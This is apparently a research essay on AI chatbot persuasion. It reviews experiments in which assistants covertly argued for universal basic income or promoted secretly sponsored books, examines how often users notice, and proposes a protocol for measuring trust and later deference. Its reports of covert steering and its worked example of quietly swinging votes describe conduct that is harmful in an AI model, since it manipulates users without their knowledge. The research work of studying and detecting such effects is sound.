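Trust in the assistant probably did not fall by more than about 0.035 standard deviations, even though the same people found it more biased. The two ratings used different comparison groups, but this probably matters little because both groups had the same unmodified assistant. Someone may trust an assistant with recipes and spreadsheets while finding it opinionated about economics, and a general question about trust would mostly measure trust in it for everyday tasks. Trust is an unreliable warning sign in other settings too. In the conspiracy experiments, it rose more when the model argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

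Actual use is harder to interpret because participants had a financial reason to keep using the assistant even if they liked it less. At the pre-trial rate of about five messages per conversation, each person in the covert group would have sent a little over 300 messages during the eight weeks. The estimated loss of four messages is therefore about 1%, and a loss of more than 5% is unlikely. Participants' stated intentions could predict what they would do without payment, or they could be mild complaints that never lead anyone to switch. Researchers could find out by ending the payments and recording who keeps using the assistant.

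### The commercial cost of persuasion

Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion would hurt a company because users who notice it may leave. To have more influence, the company would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and both would make the attempt easier to notice. The reaction can be large. In the open conversation, people rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated its chatbot, which discussed autumn. They also rated it 1.28 higher on bias and 0.45 lower overall.

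If researchers had measured only the target attitude, the open conversation would have looked ten times as useful to a company as the covert assistant, which would have appeared to have almost no effect. Neither score would have shown that people had become less willing to use the product.

Suppose a company has a million users and quietly argues for one side of a ballot proposal. A shift of 1 percentage point would win that side about 10,000 votes. If the fall in willingness to keep using the product led 1% of users to leave, the company would lose 10,000 users. The 1% departure rate is invented, because the trial measured intentions rather than departures, but an evaluator needs some measure of the loss to judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

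Using a chatbot to persuade people may also reduce their trust in the organisation behind it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of political outreach. People thought outreach was less acceptable, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation responsible, when it aimed to persuade rather than inform. They also judged it more harshly when an AI carried it out. Participants only imagined being contacted, and the descriptions stated the aim openly, so the results show how people might react once they know about a campaign.

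The commercial limit depends on people noticing the persuasion, and in other settings they often don't. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". Among people using a search engine that listed sponsored titles first, 22.4% chose one. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote those titles and 40.7% with a chatbot told to hide its intent. Only 22.3% of the first chatbot's users and 14.6% of the second's reported noticing any bias.

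Every conversation in the bookshop was an opportunity to promote a sponsored book, whereas UBI seldom came up in the eight-week trial. The trial's small effect may therefore be due more to how rarely people discuss policy than to any weakness of covert persuasion. The shopping experiment does support the idea that people respond negatively when they discover covert persuasion. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 points, from roughly a third, in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. It barely changed among people who used the search engine.

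### Whether seeming biased weakens later persuasion

Covert persuasion partly undermines itself if people who find an assistant biased are harder to persuade next time. The eight-week trial could not test whether covert persuasion had made people more resistant, because the covert group's final chat was about autumn. An open argument on a new subject would have tested this.

The pilot could also test whether one covert campaign weakens the next, because the researchers assigned people to the one-sided or balanced account of social media independently of their later group in the UBI trial. If so, the arguments about UBI should have had less effect on people who had received the one-sided account. Velez and colleagues report how the pilot changed views of social media, but not whether it changed responses to persuasion about UBI.

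More direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed how biased people thought the AI was before they talked to it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1 then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

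Among people who read no warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points (23% less) after the lighter warning and by 0.86 points (28% less) after the stronger one. The stronger warning also lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to use AI again to challenge one's opinions by 0.20. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were still paying attention.

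This shows that believing an assistant is politically biased can make it less persuasive. However, nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after an explicit warning about the opposing party. The covert assistant made people see it as only 0.12 standard deviations more biased, and nobody had told them which party it supposedly favoured. Any resulting loss of later influence would probably be much smaller than 28%.

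#### Warnings about persuasion

A warning can help protect people from AI persuasion without claiming that the AI favours one party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand told people that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in another, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, they estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the model would argue gave no detectable extra protection.

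The 48% is an average of percentage reductions across topics and types of argument. The average reduction was 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the results differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain. In both this study and the one by DiGiuseppe and Robison, everyone had a persuasive conversation, so the randomised comparison measures only the effect of the warnings.

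General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 after these warnings, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. A warning can therefore make people harder to persuade without greatly changing how much they say they trust AI.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a larger change in how people saw the chatbot. Telling people about its persuasive purpose cut the shift in their opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. People who were told also argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this reaction when people recognise an attempt to influence them. The same disclosure changed both outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether colder feelings caused the resistance or just accompanied it.

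Warnings do not always reduce an AI's influence. When the shopping experiment added a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a reliable difference. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI suggested one-sided ways to finish their sentences. Their views moved towards the side the suggestions supported. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warnings before and after the task made no difference.

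Warnings protected people less from a book recommendation or half a sentence than from a chatbot that openly argued about housing, possibly because the first two gave them less to argue with. The covert assistant's brief asides about UBI fall somewhere between these cases, so it's unclear how much a warning would have protected its users.

### Other topics, longer use and stronger models

UBI was a favourable topic for covert persuasion. Economic problems were the subject of 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. An assistant that waited for natural openings would rarely get to argue about immigration or abortion, and people with firmer views would be harder to persuade. People often ask about health and personal finance because they want advice, so a trial on one of those subjects might find a larger effect on both the target attitude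 and opinions of the assistant.

The trial also did not measure how long the impression of bias lasts. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect on UBI views was so small. That was reasonable for UBI views, since there was little effect that could fade. But it meant that nobody checked whether people still found the assistant biased a month later, or whether their trust had begun to fall.

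More persuasive models might have had a larger effect. Only 28% of participants ever used the Claude option, and in a separate single-conversation experiment, Claude moved views on UBI by 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues also compared companies' models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt. Neither change would make users discuss the chosen topic more often, but a better model might shift views more each time it came up.

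Nobody tested whether using the covert assistant for eight weeks changed how readily people followed its advice on unrelated questions. The steady trust ratings can't answer this, because Jones and colleagues found that people could rate an assistant as often wrong and still adopt its next answer. Someone who noticed a slant in the assistant's remarks about the economy might check its next claim about a medicine more carefully, or might accept it as readily as before.

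## How to measure trust, warmth and later deference

An evaluator could find out whether a persuasive conversation changes how people treat later advice by adding an unrelated advice task, a short set of ratings and two follow-up surveys to the standard test. Researchers have already used most of these parts separately. In the table, "new" means that none of the AI studies described so far included that part.

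| Stage | What happens | Published or new |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Participants rate the target attitude and their trust in AI | Published |
| Conversation | Researchers randomly assign participants to one of four groups | Each kind of group published; the combination is new |
| Straight afterwards | Participants rate the target attitude and the assistant, and answer unrelated questions with its advice | Ratings published; unrelated advice after a political or similar argument is new |
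| One week and one month later | Participants repeat the ratings and get new advice questions | Published for the target attitude; new for trust and deference after one persuasive chat |
| Debriefing | Researchers correct false claims at once and explain the study's purpose at a randomly chosen time | Debriefing published; random timing new |

### Rating the assistant

Several questions measure trust more reliably than one, because errors in individual answers partly cancel out. In their fact-checking experiment, Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7: that AI chatbots are reliable, are dependable, have integrity and can be trusted. They adapted the statements from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's 2000 scale of trust in automation and from a short form that McGrath and colleagues validated in 2025. The average rating was 3.4. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how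 closely answers to the statements correlate, was 0.93 out of a possible 1.

A high alpha shows that the answers are consistent, but all four statements are positive, so a person who agrees with everything will also look trusting. An evaluator could add a negative statement, such as "This assistant would mislead me". The original wording is also about AI chatbots in general, not the assistant that people have just used. It makes sense to include both the original statements and a version about that assistant, and to check the new version in a pilot, because McGrath and colleagues did not validate it.

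| Outcome | Sample item | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in this assistant | "This assistant is reliable" | Reworded from Yazan and colleagues | New wording needs checking |
| Trust in AI in general | "I can trust AI chatbots" | Yazan and colleagues | One chat may barely change it |
| Warmth | "The answers the chatbot gave were friendly" | Yazan and colleagues | Plain chatbots already score high |
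| Competence | "How competent was the AI chatbot you interacted with?" | Five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues | A single question, and fluent errors may raise the score |
| Perceived bias | "The AI chatbot provided me with a balanced and objective perspective" | Manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues | People may mistake agreement for balance |
| Willingness to return | "I would use this assistant again" | Similar items in several trials | An intention, not behaviour |

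The warmth scale leaves little room for scores to rise. In the fact-checking experiment, participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the deliberately warm one 5.7. The scale could therefore miss a rise in warmth among people who already find the assistant friendly. The five-day trial used five pairs of opposites, including unfriendly–friendly, unkind–kind and dislike–like. These pairs combine warmth with liking, but a user can dislike an assistant they find friendly.

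People may distrust an assistant because they think it is ignorant or because they think it is dishonest. Jones and colleagues asked about honest mistakes and deliberate deception separately. The protocol should include those questions because the two suspicions call for different remedies. A company can address doubts about competence by improving accuracy, but this won't reassure people who think the assistant is working for someone else.

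Rating trust can make people suspicious of the advice, and taking the advice can change the rating. The evaluator should therefore ask a random half of the participants for their ratings first and compare the two halves.

### An advice task that is half wrong

People's trust ratings don't reliably predict who will follow an assistant. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to side with it against the experts. An evaluator who saw only the trust ratings would have expected these people to side with it less often. This is a correlation, and people may misjudge their own knowledge.

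In the advice task, participants answer ten questions about percentages, such as how much of a country was forest in 2020. They give a first answer, see the assistant's answer, and then give a final answer. The assistant is right on five questions and wrong on five. Researchers pay participants for accuracy and don't reveal the correct answers until the study ends. They score each question by weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first answer toward the assistant's, as a share of the distance between the two.

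The assistant should appear under the same name and in the same window as before, so people recognise it. Its replies should be short and identical for everyone, so any difference between groups comes from the earlier conversation and not from new persuasion. A random half of participants could instead get the advice from an AI with a different name. If they also deferred more, the earlier conversation would have changed how they treat AI advice in general.

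Wrong advice has to be about as plausible as right advice, or people will reject it for reasons unrelated to trust. Suppose people in a pilot typically guess 45% and the true figure is 75%. The assistant would then give 75% as right advice and 15% as wrong advice, both 30 points from the typical guess. For each participant, researchers choose at random which questions get wrong advice. Yazan and colleagues did this with six questions, which kept each question's difficulty separate from the accuracy of the advice.

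Such questions also go out of date quickly. The researchers had planned to choose questions chatbots had answered badly from a public collection, but newer models got most of them right, so the researchers wrote five of the six themselves. Soon after the experiment, Guyana overtook Suriname as the country with the most forest per person, which changed one of the answers. A month-long study should ask about a fixed year and script the assistant's errors in advance.

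Weight of advice is also unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 74%, sees 75% and settles on 77% scores (77 − 74) / (75 − 74) = 3, even though their answer moved only 3 points. Researchers can exclude cases where the first answer and the advice are less than 5 points apart, and set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. They should choose these rules before they see the data, because the choice can change the result.

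#### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

The invented weights below show why one average is not enough.

| Result | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| More deference | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Better calibrated trust | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| General wariness | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

People in the third row use good advice more and bad advice less than the comparison group, which is what an evaluator should hope for, yet their average use of advice is the same as that group's. People in the second row follow both good and bad advice more.

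Yazan and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation in real data. Each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied a participant's odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and about 0.7 when it was wrong. Because the chatbot was right half the time, these effects offset each other when all the answers were combined, and the figure was 1.06, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

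Half the questions should be ones that many people can roughly answer, and half should be ones that people guess poorly without help, because people may resist errors they can spot but still follow the assistant on everything else.

### Four groups and what they separate

One group talks to an AI that argues for a position, and a second talks to a neutral AI about the same topic. A third talks to an AI about something else, such as planning a holiday. A fourth reads a text containing the persuasive AI's arguments.

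| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Persuasive AI and neutral AI on the same topic | Arguing for one side |
| Neutral AI on the same topic and AI on another topic | Discussing the topic at all |
| Persuasive AI and AI on another topic | Both of these together |
| Persuasive AI and static text | Getting the arguments through a conversation |

If the budget covers only two groups, the best choice is the persuasive AI and the AI on another topic. Comparing them shows how a persuasive conversation differs from ordinary use, and a conversation on another topic is easy to write. A neutral conversation on the same topic is harder to write because people often read neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found.

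Researchers need to design the static text as carefully as the AI. In the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, the flip cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible readers in the health experiment but only 17% in the finance experiment. This may be partly because the health cards quoted supposed customers, while the finance cards summarised supposed analysts. The study reported the AI's effects relative to these cards, so the same AI would look more powerful when compared with the weaker cards. To avoid this, researchers could write the arguments first and give them to both the model and the people who read the static text.

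People who only read a text have no assistant to rate, but they can still rate AI in general and take the advice task, where they meet the assistant for the first time. Researchers can't measure the effect of simply chatting with an AI from these four groups, because the static text is also persuasive. They would need a fifth group that reads something unrelated.

### Surveys after a week and a month

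Both follow-up surveys repeat the ratings and use new advice questions of similar difficulty. The one-week survey matters because a small change in trust could vanish within a month, and with only a one-month survey, an evaluator could not tell whether the change had lasted one day or twenty. A random half of participants should skip the trust ratings on the first day, so that researchers can check whether answering them affects later answers.

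Most participants will use other chatbots between surveys. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked people how often they used AI, and controlling for this did not change which differences between groups were statistically significant. A month leaves much more time for other assistants to have an effect, so the follow-ups should ask how often people have used them since the last survey.

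The model may also become unavailable. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiments. Scripted advice solves this within a study because the model doesn't have to be running a month later. Researchers should also save the conversations, the instructions and the exact model version so that others can check the results.

#### Testing for a sleeper effect

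A sleeper effect requires a reason to distrust a message, and that reason must fade sooner than the message's own effect. To test for one, researchers would tell a random half of the persuasive group, right after the chat, that the assistant was instructed to argue for one side. They would also randomly assign people to give their opinion either immediately or a month later. A control group that chatted about another topic would answer on the same schedule, to show how opinions drift without persuasion. In a true sleeper effect, agreement among people told about the instructions would rise relative to the control group's and end above it.

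Pratkanis and colleagues produced the sleeper effect most reliably when people noted the main arguments, then saw the discounting cue and immediately rated the source's trustworthiness. In a chat study, participants could write down the assistant's two best arguments before seeing the disclosure. Researchers would first need a pilot to find a disclosure that cancels most of the persuasion. If even a blunt disclosure leaves most of the persuasion in place, as AI labels have, they should drop this part of the protocol.

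The test also needs far more people than psychologists have usually recruited. In the six-week experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues, the two groups that saw the cue last had 62 and 54 people. The researchers calculated that each group gave them only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. With AI the shift may be even smaller, because about 3 points of persuasion remain after a month, which is only about 0.1 standard deviations on a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points.

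To detect a rise of 0.1 with 80% probability, researchers would need about 3,140 people in each of four cells (disclosure or other topic, answering now or later), or 12,560 in total. If everyone answered both times and the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, researchers would need only about 940 people in each of two groups. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would hide a sleeper effect.

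### Debriefing

Participants who have heard false or one-sided claims are entitled to an explanation. In the manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz. Jones and colleagues warned students in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and showed them the correct answer to every question at the end. Neither study had a later survey, so debriefing participants at the end of the session did not affect any measurements.

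A study with follow-ups faces a harder choice about when to correct false claims. If researchers correct them on the first day, they can measure only the lasting effect of persuasion and correction combined. If they wait a month, someone may act on a false claim about a medicine. An ethics committee would probably insist on immediate correction wherever a false belief could do harm, and rightly so.

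Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing what the AI argues about. The flood-barrier experiment used an invented city, and both the experts and the assistant offered opinions rather than facts, so nobody left with a false belief about the world. But such a study can't measure how long the effects of misinformation last.

Delaying the explanation of the study's design is easier to justify. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues waited until the end to tell people which version of the chatbot they had, then sent the explanation to everyone, including those who had left early. The protocol could correct false claims immediately for all participants, but tell a random half on the first day that the AI had instructions to persuade them and the rest after the last survey.

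Comparing the halves would show whether debriefing changes trust. People might trust AI less once they know what it was told to do, or trust it more because the researchers were open about it. The early explanation is also a disclosure given after the message, so it can serve as the discounting cue in the sleeper-effect test without requiring more participants.

The advice task needs a separate rule because participants who learned the correct answers on the first day would have feedback on the assistant's accuracy, which Jones and colleagues showed strongly affects deference. Those answers can wait until the end, since a wrong idea about some country's forests is harmless for a month.

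### How many people the test needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. For a comparison of two equal groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and d is the standardised effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The table rounds to the nearest ten, and later paragraphs explain its last two columns.

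| Standardised effect | People per group | With a strict correction for five outcomes | To show that any effect is smaller than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 170 | 260 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 580 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,340 | 1,710 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 9,340 | 6,850 |

Akbulut and colleagues planned their five-day trial to detect an effect of 0.3, aiming for 380 people per group to get 90% power after correction. That effect size is sensible for most psychology, but a trial designed around it would usually miss a difference as small as the 0.1 in trust that the conspiracy experiments found.

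Asking participants to rate their trust before the conversation as well as after it can reduce the number of people needed. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the later one, which reduces the required sample from 1,570 people per group to about 800. The sample for weight of advice can be reduced this way only if participants also answer a few advice questions before the conversation.

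Asking each person more questions also helps, up to a point. Suppose people's typical weights of advice differ with a standard deviation of 0.20, and one person's weight varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35. Detecting a change of 0.05 would then take about 1,020 people per group with one question each, 405 with five and 290 with twenty. Five questions of each kind is a reasonable compromise, since another fifteen would reduce the required sample relatively little and tire participants.

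#### Naming the outcomes in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before looking at the data. It stops researchers from testing twenty outcomes and presenting only the one that worked. The protocol could name five main outcomes: the target attitude, the weight given to right advice, the weight given to wrong advice, trust in this assistant and perceived warmth. Everything else would count as exploratory. Researchers can still change the plan for good reason if they disclose the change. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, planned four analyses of comfort with different advisers, but ran a single one instead and explained why.

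Even with only five tests, a false positive is more likely than with one. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each result needs p below 0.01. Holm's method is less conservative. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows a few false findings but limits their expected share of all positive findings.

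Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni correction leaves one result significant, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Akbulut and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg for their preregistered outcomes, which suits a search for side effects that others will follow up. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model might prefer Holm for the two advice measures, because a single false alarm could have serious consequences. But missing a harm has serious consequences too, and every correction makes that more likely.

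#### Showing that an effect is negligible

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there was no effect. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations. They conclude that the effect is negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and +0.1.

Only some of the null results described earlier would pass this test. The trust result from the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues passes, because even its 95% interval lies inside these limits. The flood-barrier experiment was too small to pass. With about 100 people per version, its 90% interval would extend about 0.23 on either side of the estimate.

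#### People who leave

Researchers running a month-long study have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. Fewer than 10% left the five-day trial, but participants had been asked to commit to all five sessions, were sent up to three reminders a day and were paid a bonus for finishing. More people may drop out over a month, so 25% is a more cautious guess. At that rate, researchers would need to start with about 2,090 people per group for 1,570 to finish.

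Drop-out distorts results more when it depends on what people thought of the assistant. For example, trust might average 3.50 in the control group, where 20% of people leave at random. In the persuasive group, 20% leave because they disliked the assistant. Their trust averages 2.50, while those who stay average 3.60. Persuasion would appear to raise trust by 0.10, although the true average for the whole persuasive group is 3.38, which is 0.12 lower than in the control group.

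In the five-day trial, people left every group at about the same rate. That is reassuring, but the groups in this example also lose people at equal rates. Researchers should compare the first-day ratings of those who leave and those who stay. They should also send the follow-up invitations themselves, so that people who dislike the assistant have less reason to ignore them.

### Two models with the same persuasion score

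Suppose an evaluator tests two models, and each moves the target attitude by 10 points. In the comparison group, the average weight of advice is 0.40. After talking to model A, people give later advice a weight of 0.45, and after talking to model B they give it 0.35.

Over the following weeks, each person consults the same assistant 20 times. Each time, its advice differs from their first answer by 30 points. The change in weight adds or removes 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points of movement per consultation, or a total of 30 points over the 20 consultations.

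| | Comparison group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the target attitude | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight of later advice | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Total movement over 20 consultations | 240 | 270 | 210 |

The models would score the same on the standard test, but their users' later movement differs by 60 points, six times the shift the test measured.

This comparison assumes that the change in weight lasts for all 20 consultations and applies equally to every subject. It also assumes a gap of 30 points each time, although people who ask an assistant for help often have no first answer. The total of 30 points is spread over 20 separate questions, so no single belief moves by that much, and a point on a trivial question counts as much as a point on an important one.

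The first assumption is the weakest. If the change shrank by 10% with each consultation, the total would be about 13 points instead of 30, which is still more than the original 10. Even if the change lasted in full for only seven consultations and then vanished, it would add 10.5 points.

More movement is not necessarily worse. If the assistant gives right advice 80% of the time and people follow right and wrong advice equally, 24 of model A's extra 30 points are towards the truth and 6 are away from it. Model B's users lose the same amounts of each. On these figures, model A leaves its users better informed, unless someone uses their extra deference to mislead them. An evaluator needs the separate weights for right and wrong advice to make this calculation.

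The example also helps to set the limits for an equivalence test. Even a change in weight of 0.02 amounts to 12 points over the same 20 consultations. An evaluator would need about 2,700 people per group to rule out a change of that size, if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.25.

### Cost

The five-day trial paid people $20 an hour, plus $4 for finishing. Suppose a study of four groups pays the same rates, the first session takes 35 minutes and each follow-up takes 15, and 25% of participants drop out before the first follow-up. Payments to participants would total about $186,000 for a study that can detect an effect of 0.1, or about $276,000 with the strict correction for five outcomes. If an effect of 0.2 is the smallest that matters, the uncorrected total falls to about $46,000. These figures exclude recruitment fees, staff and computing.

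Testing a model in one country may not be enough, because trust may respond differently elsewhere. In the manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the United Kingdom and the United States on each outcome and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons.

A large AI company could easily afford these sums, but they are a lot for a university group. A much cheaper version would provide most of the value by adding ratings and ten advice questions to a persuasion study that someone is already running. This would take perhaps six more minutes and cost $2 per person, or about $6,300 for two groups of 1,570. It would show whether there are any changes to follow up, but not how long they last.

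### Whether simulated users could replace people

A language model can simulate a participant for very little money. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their experiments with people, giving the simulated participants different levels of expertise and resistance. One ethical advantage is that the researchers could push the tested model to behave worse than they would have allowed with a real person.

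The simulated conversations overstated how often the model used manipulative tactics. With real people, about 30% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, and about 9% when it was only given a goal. Both rates were higher when the same model talked to simulated people, and the researchers think this is because real and simulated participants behave differently. Trust is harder to measure with simulated people, because it is a change in the person rather than in the model's replies.

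A simulated user can produce a trust rating, but only by predicting what someone might write. It doesn't spend a month using other chatbots, forget who made an argument, or risk its own money on an answer. An evaluator who wants to rely on simulations must first show that they reproduce results from people that the simulating model could not have read about, including the separate weights people give to right and wrong advice. Until then, simulations are better suited to piloting a study. Before anyone pays 6,000 participants, they can reveal that an assistant meant to be neutral keeps taking sides or that one meant to persuade refuses to argue.

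Automated scoring is a safer way to save resources, though its reliability depends on the task. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues used a model to match participants' answers to a fixed list, and it miscounted in only 2 of 1,000 test cases. In the other study, the model used to detect manipulative tactics agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones. Answers that participants type as percentages don't need a judge, which is another reason to build the advice task around numbers.
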